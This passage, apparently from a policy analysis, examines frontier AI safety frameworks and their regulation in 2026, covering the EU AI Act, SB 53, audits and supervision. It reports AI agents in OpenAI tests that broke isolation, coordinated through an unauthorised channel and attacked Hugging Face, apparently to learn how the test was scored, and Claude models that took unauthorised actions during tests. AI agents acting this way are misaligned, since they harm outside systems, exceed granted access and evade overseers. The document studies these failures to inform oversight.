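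Casper and his co-authors classed 211 findings as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and a hazard that developers' own safety frameworks treat as credible. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The study documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in only one case.

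The 86% is the share of findings with no documented response, and companies may have acted on some of these. A developer may fix a flaw without announcing it, sometimes because an announcement would help attackers, or announce the fix without crediting whoever found the flaw. The study documents a response to 25 of the 179 findings, so the true response rate could be anywhere between 14% and 100%. The definition also leaves out some useful responses. If Anthropic corrected its account of the survey because of METR's review, the correction would improve the public record but would not count as a safeguard.

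Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has acted on a problem. This is a weakness even if most companies respond well, because a careless company looks the same as one that fixes problems quietly. Casper and his co-authors compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

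A duty to respond to reported hazards would be a modest and useful rule. A company might, for example, have 60 days to fix a hazard or explain why it would not. A procedural reviewer could easily check that the company had answered every finding on time, but someone with expertise would still have to judge whether the answers were adequate. Without that second check, a company could comply by giving weak reasons for not fixing any of the hazards.

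### The Hugging Face incident

Reviewers can also work back from an incident to its causes. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber skills attacked Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

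By then OpenAI had begun to change its practice. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala) reported that in August the company paused some of its training for two weeks and announced a new version of its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that additional monitoring increased OpenAI's computing needs by about 20%. These steps also followed the company's finding that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk, so the incident was not their only cause. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of frontier models that involves tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training systems.

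OpenAI may have broken its framework, or it may have followed a framework that overlooked the danger. Under the 2025 version, a model at the "High" level needed safeguards before deployment, and only a model at the "Critical" level also needed them during development. OpenAI did not find that any model was Critical until September. The harm in July came from a test before any release. OpenAI could therefore probably have met every fixed duty in the framework and still had the incident, which suggests that the main fault was a gap in the framework.

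The framework left the safety of testing mostly to judgement, and this judgement was also poor. Someone had decided that isolation was enough, but OpenAI later concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. A substantive reviewer might have asked in June how the company would notice an escape, but this question is much easier to think of in hindsight, as with the fuel leaks on the Nimrod.

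None of this proves that OpenAI complied. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, not whether staff had followed the framework. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the company's culture. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, he called the incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. If a court agrees, better thresholds would not be enough to fix the problem.

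Anthropic's experience supports the view that the frameworks shared a blind spot. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and other systems during security tests. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, Anthropic attributed these to a mistake in setting up an outside test environment, and suspended external cyber tests for several weeks. Two companies with quite different policies had both failed to contain models during tests.

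The explanation a company chooses affects what it fixes. If a faulty setup caused the incidents, Anthropic needs a better procedure for setting up tests. If the models were also too willing to attack systems without permission, Anthropic needs to revise its judgement about their behaviour. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom thezvi quotes, says that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from this. CNA describes a further case that a faulty setup can't explain, in which Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions.

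### What incidents can reveal

A serious incident is stronger evidence about a company's risk management than a year without one. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of a serious incident each year, a careless one has a 20% chance, and an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be either. After an incident, the observer should think there is an 80% chance that the company is careless and a 20% chance that it was careful but unlucky. After a year without an incident, the chance that it is careless falls only from 50% to about 46%, so a company that cites such a year is offering weak evidence that it is careful.

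Incident counts can also mislead, because a developer that detects 80 of its 100 incidents will look worse than one that detects 20 of 200. If regulators or journalists compared the numbers of detected incidents, they would reward the developer whose monitoring is weaker. A reviewer would need to find out how each incident was detected and how many others the developer could have missed.

METR has proposed reviews along these lines. It would analyse a developer's internal incidents, ask whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour, and assess whether the developer's own AI agents could do serious harm without detection. METR argued in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that periodically assessing a whole company was much more promising for risks from misalignment than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging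 Face during a test, so a review at launch would have come too late.

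## How regulators use safety frameworks

METR and Apollo can examine Anthropic and OpenAI only on terms that the companies accept. Governments can require a safety framework by law, but they then have to decide how much of its content to dictate, who can see the evidence behind it, and whether anyone outside the company can reject its conclusions. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws that differ on these points, while the White House had settled for a voluntary accord.

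### Rules, principles and the order to introduce them

A regulator might set a rule, such as requiring developers to run a particular biological test on every model before release, or a principle, such as requiring models to be "safe and secure" and leaving developers to work out how. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. Rules tell companies in advance what they must do and are easy to enforce, but whoever writes them must already know what safe behaviour looks like. Rules for a new technology also go out of date quickly, and companies may treat them as boxes to tick or search them for loopholes. A standard example is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

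Principles need less updating, put the burden on the people who know most about the technology, and give companies a reason to invent better safeguards. However, they cost more to enforce, and companies can't be sure how to satisfy them. A regulator may also treat similar companies differently, sometimes for bad reasons.

Most regulation mixes broad principles with specific rules, often set by different bodies. A legislature might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, a regulator might require the tests before each release, and a standards body might describe how to run them. Schuett and colleagues argue that how specific each requirement should be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether a particular action would clearly reduce it, how much companies need certainty, and how far companies' interests differ from the public's.

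By these criteria, a government could already make a rule specifying which facts developers must report about their models. A requirement to have a safety framework should stay fairly abstract for now, because the risks are changing, capability thresholds are new, good practice in testing does not yet exist, and experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities. Schuett and colleagues think legislation could be at least as specific as the promises companies made in Seoul.

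They would therefore begin with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how companies apply them, and add rules as practice matures. Regulators would urgently need to hire people with the expertise to do this. American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order. It began with detailed rules, which did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and became more principle-based from the 1990s. But AI regulators know less than the industry they oversee, whereas nuclear regulators started out knowing more because the military had developed the technology.

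Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their proposal and accept that rules might be better if some of these are wrong. One assumption is that many safety practices are still immature. This is less true now than in 2024, at least for misuse. Anthropic has run classifiers against biological weapons requests since May 2025, so requiring every developer of a comparable model to have some filter of this kind would no longer be much of a gamble. Setting a legal threshold for automated research would still be a gamble, because Anthropic has repeatedly had to redefine its own.

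Another assumption is that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey supports this, because few legislators would have thought to prohibit the survey's flaws in advance. But METR had run similar surveys, and most governments have nobody with that experience. If a government adopts principles before it can supervise compliance with them, each company decides what its own duty means, with nobody checking.

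### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test and secure these models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework, define their own risk tiers and justify their criteria for accepting a risk. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties through its AI Office, by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*).

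California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, such as thresholds, safeguards, security and internal governance, but leaves the content to the company. It defines catastrophic risk more broadly than Alaga and colleagues, who started at 10,000 deaths. The law starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

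| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |
| **Who writes the detailed standard** | The developer, following steps in the Code | The developer, on subjects the law lists | The developer, on subjects the law lists | The developer |
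| **What the developer must publish** | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk | Its framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Its framework | Nothing by law |
| **What it files privately** | Full framework, model reports and serious incidents | Summaries of risks from internal use, and critical incidents | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Nothing by law |
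| **Who can question the substance** | The AI Office | No official has an express power to reject a framework | A new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess developers | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | None |

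Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois goes further than California by requiring independent audits from 2028.

President Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the federal approach as favouring industry self-regulation over government oversight. The state laws may not all survive this conflict with federal policy. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*,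 notes that a Department of Justice task force is targeting California's AI laws.

A company with €40 billion in annual turnover could owe the EU €1.2 billion in penalties. California would have to penalize it for more than a thousand violations to reach that amount.

California and the EU also differ in who can see the information. California makes companies publish their frameworks, but its officials receive little of the evidence behind them. In the EU, officials can see the full documents, but the public may see only a summary. Journalists and researchers can therefore criticise a weak framework published in California, but they can't learn much about how the company applies it. The EU's AI Office can find that out, but if it is too lenient, outsiders have little evidence with which to challenge it.

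### Promises that are easy to keep

A company that violates its own published framework can face a fine under SB 53. This makes voluntary promises enforceable in court without requiring legislators to write technical standards they don't understand, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

Suppose a company promises 40 specific actions a year and has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. It should expect to miss two, and has an 87% chance of missing at least one. If each miss counted as a violation, the expected fine could be as high as $2 million. A rival whose framework lists the same 40 actions as things it "may consider" could skip all of them without breaking a promise. Even if the first company could easily afford the fine, a proven breach could embarrass it and help people who sue it, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to copy its rival's wording.

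If a company includes a testing deadline in the framework it publishes under SB 53, a three-day delay like Anthropic's in 2024 could now break the law, even if the delay improved the tests. The law softens this effect by basing the penalty on how serious the violation is. A company can also put its more ambitious goals in a separate document, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

It is unclear how much vagueness SB 53 has caused. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" throughout the frameworks they scored in 2025, before the law took effect. Companies evidently had other reasons to keep their options open, including uncertainty about what would work, and the law adds another.

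The case for publishing frameworks is that anyone can see when a promise is vague. Stelling and colleagues could score twelve frameworks only because the companies had published them, and the highest-scoring framework on each criterion shows what other companies could also promise. SB 53 makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, because a company that makes a material change has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can't legally claim to have a safeguard that it knows doesn't exist.

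Exposure changes a company's behaviour only if someone it depends on reacts. Customers and investors have shown little sign of doing so, as Anthropic's record stock market listing suggests. Legislators may be more likely to react. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 largely as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It argues that governments may entrench bad policies if they act early, but leave people at risk of serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some means of checking it.

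On this view, a framework full of empty promises is useful because it shows legislators that they need to set a minimum themselves. California may be about to do that. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight on 18 November. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the recommendations include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. But the year's incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, probably did more to prompt this than weak wording in a framework. The recommendations also need legislation. Moses points out that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that one that takes effect sooner generally needs a two-thirds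 vote or a place in the budget.

A law can reduce the reward for vagueness by penalising companies for having inadequate frameworks as well as for breaking them. Suppose there were a 30% chance that a regulator would find the vague framework inadequate and fine the company $20 million. The company's expected cost would be $6 million, three times that of the company with the precise framework. The EU comes closer to this than California does, because developers in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risk whatever they promise in their frameworks, and a company that has kept every promise may still have failed to do so.

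### Choices that look like measurements

Martino Lena doubts that the EU's rules achieve this in practice. The Code names the stages at which companies must give an explanation, but largely lets them decide what is relevant and how much to disclose. A company can therefore comply while revealing little, and some of the most important choices are never presented as choices.

One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refuses a dangerous task during a capability test, which leaves unclear whether it could have done the task. OpenAI took the cautious approach of counting refusals as successes, which risks overstating the model's ability but avoids missing a danger. This is a judgement about which mistake is worse, though a reader could easily take it for a technical detail.

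How testers count refusals can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40, fails 40 and refuses 20. It scores 60% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 50% if they are left out. With a threshold of 55%, only the first method would trigger the duty. A regulator who received the score without the method could not tell that a company using a different method would have reported the same model as below the threshold.

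Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle at which such choices arise. Companies would have to state what they chose at each point and why, but could choose as they liked. The Office could then compare companies and ask why one differed from the rest. Because this rule would specify where companies must give reasons without specifying which reasons are good enough, it would probably go out of date more slowly than a fixed test.

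The list would also make vague frameworks harder to write, because a missing answer is easier to notice than a missing topic. But companies could fill it in with standard phrases, and someone at the Office would still have to recognise a bad reason. The list would also miss any choice nobody thought of when writing it.

### Audits and whistleblowers

Legislators who don't want to judge a company's reasoning themselves can have private auditors check it. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that California passed in September 2026 on who these auditors may be. From January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had major responsibility at the client for what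 is being reviewed. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-credentialed auditors, called Independent Verification Organizations.

Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 gives developers a legal incentive to get one, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone sues the company over harm from its AI. This seems a sensible compromise. If an audit gave complete protection, companies would look for the most lenient auditor, and if it gave none, few would pay for an audit.

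AB 1405 defines these audits as checks on the controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For SB 53, this would mostly mean checking whether the company followed its own framework. Any vagueness in the framework would therefore make the audit's standard vague too. If a company promised to "consider" delaying a dangerous model, a brief committee discussion could be enough to pass. The audits in Illinois will have the same weakness if they check only whether companies kept their promises.

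Independence rules also can't give auditors a large number of potential clients. If an auditor worked only for five frontier developers that paid equal fees, an unhappy client that left would cost it a fifth of its revenue. A regulator could reduce the pressure to please clients by choosing the auditor or paying it from a levy on the industry.

Employees often know things that an auditor will not think to ask about. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the authorities. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground covers a reckless release that breaks no rule, which the companies' own reporting channels are poor at catching.

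The protection does not cover everyone who might notice a danger, and an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety would have to rely on more general laws. Legal protection may also be too weak to outweigh other pressures on staff. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that former employees of AI companies told a British parliamentary inquiry about contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that discourage people from raising concerns. A person who expects to lose valuable shares by speaking out may stay silent even if the company can't legally dismiss them.

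### Who should judge the substance

Audits and whistleblowers can reveal the facts, but someone still has to decide whether a company's risk is too high. In banking, supervisors decide this, and they can demand information and have wide discretion in how they use it. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should supervise frontier AI companies too, because no other kind of regulation can limit the dangers while keeping the benefits.

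The paper sets three conditions for giving officials so much power: no other approach can achieve the aim, the aim is important enough to justify the risks of discretion, and supervision can achieve it. The first condition is plausible for frontier AI, because fixed rules go out of date and a lawsuit after a catastrophe might come too late. The second is easy to accept if the danger is mass death. The third is the hardest to meet, since it depends on whether a government can hire people who understand the models and give them enough access.

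A supervisor's advantage is clearest when a company has broken no rule. For instance, if a model scored just below a threshold, the supervisor could still request another week of testing or insist on stronger filters in the meantime.

The same freedom could let a supervisor harass one company and indulge another. A government that wants its own companies to win an AI race might appoint supervisors who ask for very little. Written reasons and a right of appeal would help expose unfair harshness, because the company would complain. They would do less about leniency, since neither the company nor the supervisor would have a reason to object. Publishing the supervisor's conclusions would at least let others object.

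The UK has expertise but no such powers. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it is not a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments differ. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic has already released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access.

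The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, identified ten gaps in British safeguards. Developers had told it that they would not release unsafe models. But it found that they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session that would divide the work among three bodies:

- ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept
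- the AI Security Institute would provide the technical evidence
- a separate regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to require independent checks, pause high-risk training, block releases and suspend services

This division has much in its favour. Whether faster medical research is worth a small chance of mass death is a political question, and experts in machine learning have no special authority to answer it. Koessler and colleagues also considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Keeping the institute separate from enforcement might preserve some of the trust that leads companies to share information with it, although they may share less once they know a regulator could act on the results.

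However, the line between evidence and acceptable risk is hard to draw. Ministers might decide that a model must not add more than a given number of expected deaths a year. As the earlier calculations showed, two experts can produce estimates that differ tenfold, and the model's legality would then depend on which estimate the regulator accepted. The regulator would need enough expertise to make that choice, or it would in effect leave the decision to the institute. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so a British regulator could keep their models off the British market but would have more trouble stopping a training run in California.

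By early December, the government had not adopted the proposal. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for four safeguards, including one that would let independent experts assess how well companies manage their risks. He hopes to secure international agreement on them at a G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The MPs had warned ministers not to let international negotiations delay safeguards at home.

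Singer and colleagues are more cautious about California, calling SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. They argue that the state still needs more people who can evaluate models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will automate its own development. They also expect the law's effect to depend partly on how detailed companies' frameworks must be.

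The pool of experts is small, as the careers of the people behind the report illustrate. By the time it came out, one member of the writing group had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser had moved to OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves, and none of them shows that anyone's advice was biased. But a supervisor who recruits from the same pool will often employ people who used to work for the companies or hope to work for them.

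### Officials inside the laboratories

Some proposals would have supervisors work at the companies. Schuett and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it might make sense to station some regulators permanently in developers' offices. Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. In California, an executive order of 18 September called for recommendations on embedded auditors. According to Mondaq, the order also raises the possibility of a "kill switch" that the government would verify.

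An official on site could see decisions that never appear in formal reports. They might hear that a model's testers asked for two more weeks and got three days, or that a committee approved an exception without discussing it. They could also learn about internal models long before release.

Officials on site might still miss things. An official who relied on OpenAI's own monitoring in July would probably have learned of the attack on Hugging Face no sooner than the company did.

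The number of staff needed is manageable. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six researchers, so teams of that size at five companies would need 30. Finding 30 people with the right skills who will work for a government salary is harder. Officials who spend years in one company's offices may also come to share its outlook. A regulator could rotate them between companies, but each official would then need time to learn how the next company works, and would arrive there knowing a rival's secrets.

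It also matters who employs the inspector, because a private verifier may hope for more work from the company, while an official answers to the government. A company can also let a voluntary arrangement like METR's lapse after an unwelcome report, whereas a statutory inspector would stay. The EU would have a further difficulty because the laboratories are mostly in the United States. The AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, but does not provide for stationing staff in a company's US offices. Unless the EU changes its law, it would probably need the company's consent to do that.

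Embedded officials would also need someone with the power to act on their findings. If an official in California concluded today that a company was about to release a dangerous model, the attorney general could sue under SB 53 over a broken promise or a misleading statement, but no one could use that law to stop the release merely because the company's judgement was wrong. In the EU, the AI Office could request that the company restrict or withdraw the model, but the office would then have to defend its own judgement of the risk against people who know the model better.

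## How firms separate legal compliance from their own risk policy

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can sue a company that breaks a promise in the framework the law requires it to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI each also keep their own risk policy, which they present as separate from their legal duties. Whether a court can enforce a promise may therefore depend on which document it is in.

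Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such plans. Anthropic explained that the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect its own view of best practice. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it wants to focus the policy on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face".

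OpenAI followed with its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after the law took effect. It designed the framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| | Anthropic: compliance document | Anthropic: own policy | OpenAI: compliance document | OpenAI: own policy |
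|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Title** | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
| **What counts as catastrophic** | Legal definitions, such as California's | The most severe harms, such as existential threats | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
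| **Risks covered** | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical threats; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| **Thresholds** | Tiers of capability | Four thresholds, with plans and recommendations for each | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation | "High" and "Critical", with required safeguards |
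| **Freedom to revise** | Must publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | Board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Legal department oversees changes; must publish material ones and reasons within 30 days | OpenAI decides |
| **Outside enforcement** | California's attorney general | None directly | California's attorney general; the European Commission, under the AI Act | None directly |

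### How bad a catastrophe has to be

In OpenAI's own policy, the death threshold for a catastrophe is at least 20 times higher than in its compliance document, and the damage threshold is at least 100 times higher. Anthropic's own policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, without figures, and leaves the legal thresholds to its compliance document.

A higher bar can be sensible if it keeps a company focused on the worst outcomes. But it means each document can cover cases the other leaves out, as three hypothetical examples show for OpenAI.

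| Case | Compliance document | Own policy |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model to attack a hospital network, and 80 patients die | Severe enough to count | Below the bar |
| A government uses a model to manipulate voters in a foreign election | Covered, but with no tiers | Left to usage policies and investigations of misuse |
| A model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in training, and OpenAI has no plans to release it | Mostly outside its scope | Safeguards required during development |

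The compliance document mostly doesn't cover the last case, because OpenAI applies its process for assessing and reducing risk to models it has released. The process covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight.

### Risks that fall between the documents

Anthropic's compliance document covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, but the company's own policy has no capability threshold for any of them. The policy does have a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic did not list among the risks when it introduced the compliance document. Anthropic has since asked for legislation on this risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's June 2026 proposal covered biological weapons, cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control and AI that automates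 its own research.

One of the precautions that set Anthropic back most was against cyberattacks, a risk for which its own policy had no threshold. In a reply reproduced by thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He thinks the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. Amodei was defending Anthropic's record, but his description of the delay as a voluntary sacrifice suggests that neither its legal compliance document nor its own risk policy required it.

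*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and opens with OpenAI's treatment of persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as seriously as cyberattacks and rated it on a scale from low to critical. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit a new definition of severe harm. The company would still act against it through usage policies, but without published thresholds. Persuasion returned as "harmful manipulation" in the compliance document of May 2026. The change was that regulators now influenced which risks were listed, and Maynard sees little evidence that the danger itself had suddenly grown.

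Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it. In his account, a risk tends to stay in a company's own framework if it is severe enough, the company can measure and audit it, and managing it does not put the company at too great a disadvantage to competitors. Risks that fail these tests can become "orphan risks".

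The EU probably did more than California to bring manipulation back. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the EU's Code of Practice names four systemic risks, including manipulation, and OpenAI's compliance document covers the same four. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it introduced its own compliance document, mainly in response to California's law.

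Difficulty of measurement is a better explanation than severity alone for why OpenAI dropped persuasion, since OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand. The old "Critical" level, as thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. Such a model could plausibly contribute to thousands of deaths. OpenAI calls its current approach exploratory and has not set any tiers. So far, the law has made OpenAI name the risk in public, which is well short of the graded scale it had in 2023.

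Maynard's paper is a preprint. He spent two days drafting a version with Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, then three days rewriting it without the model. Readers can use the dated documents to check his account of what OpenAI added and removed. But the four filters are his interpretation, and the same record could also result from a company's sincere belief that another team would handle persuasion better.

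### Thresholds with and without duties

OpenAI's compliance document reuses much of the wording of the company's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. Its top tier for cyberattacks is almost identical to the policy's "Critical" threshold, which GPT-6 Astra met in September 2026, and its middle tier for biological and chemical threats uses the same 2021 baseline as the policy's "High" threshold. The two documents differ in the consequences of reaching a threshold. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, each threshold triggers a fixed duty to have safeguards in place.

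OpenAI's compliance document attaches no fixed duties to its tiers. OpenAI considers the tiers when it decides whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", and does not deploy a model if the risk is too high. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". So OpenAI relies more on judgement in the document it wrote for regulators, and more on fixed duties in the one it wrote for itself. One would expect the reverse if the main purpose of separating the two were to keep box-ticking out of risk decisions.

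The compliance document is more demanding in other respects. It has tiers for deception and for evading monitors, though OpenAI calls them exploratory. The company's own policy treats undermining safeguards as a research subject. OpenAI must also record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning. A reviewer could use this record to check whether OpenAI reconsidered a release when one of those conditions arose.

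The compliance document also has no clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model, an option OpenAI added to its own policy in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". A company can therefore loosen its voluntary policy while keeping it as its main statement on severe risks. The missing clause may not matter much in practice, since OpenAI's risk assessments for compliance also draw on "market analyses", which could include rivals' releases.

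### Revising a promise and breaking one

Anthropic revised its own policy four times in the 19 weeks after version 3.0. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had covered systems that could significantly help teams cause catastrophes far beyond COVID-19. The threshold now covers systems that let a well-resourced team do without one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons that could do harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new wording lowers the level of harm required and makes the capability easier to test for. Defenders of a separate policy want companies to be free to make such corrections quickly.

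But SB 53 would not have prevented the correction. Anthropic would have had to publish the change and explain why it made it, which is not much more than it does voluntarily. The law has more force against a company that breaks a promise while the promise is still in effect.

This distinction matters for the dispute over Anthropic's implied promise to pause. In December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not "quietly" abandon their safety practices as models became more capable or competition intensified. Two months later, it openly dropped the promise from its voluntary policy. If the promise had been in the compliance document, Anthropic could still have withdrawn it by publishing a new version with reasons. The law would have mattered only if Anthropic had crossed a threshold and continued without the promised safeguards, and even then the fine would have been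 tiny compared with the cost of a pause.

European enforcement is less direct. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Commission is the sole enforcer of the EU's rules for these models, and that the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is not binding. The Commission would therefore have to show that OpenAI had breached the AI Act itself. If OpenAI broke a promise in its compliance document, that would be evidence of a breach, but might not be enough to prove one.

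SB 53 bans misleading statements, so a company could be liable if it used its voluntary policy to claim protections it knew it had switched off. However, a company that announces a plan and later changes its mind has not necessarily misled anyone. An employee who reports a breach of the compliance document is reporting a possible violation of SB 53, but one who reports a breach of only the voluntary policy might have to rely on the law's narrower protection for reports of serious danger to the public.

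OpenAI's compliance document and its own risk policy are also hard to separate. The compliance document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting that framework, much of which dated from 2023. A lawyer might argue that the appendix is part of OpenAI's legal framework, so OpenAI would have to give public reasons for changing it. The compliance document also copies thresholds from OpenAI's own policy, and it could become outdated if OpenAI changes them and the legal department is slow to update the copies.

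### One document or two

METR's comparison from the end of 2025 lists one published framework each for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. All five had therefore published a framework before California's SB 53 required one. Because the comparison dates from just before the law took effect, it does not show whether these firms now use the same document for legal compliance and their own risk policy or have added another. A document's title is a poor guide to its legal status, since Microsoft had already called its voluntary policy a Frontier Governance Framework when OpenAI gave that name to its compliance document.

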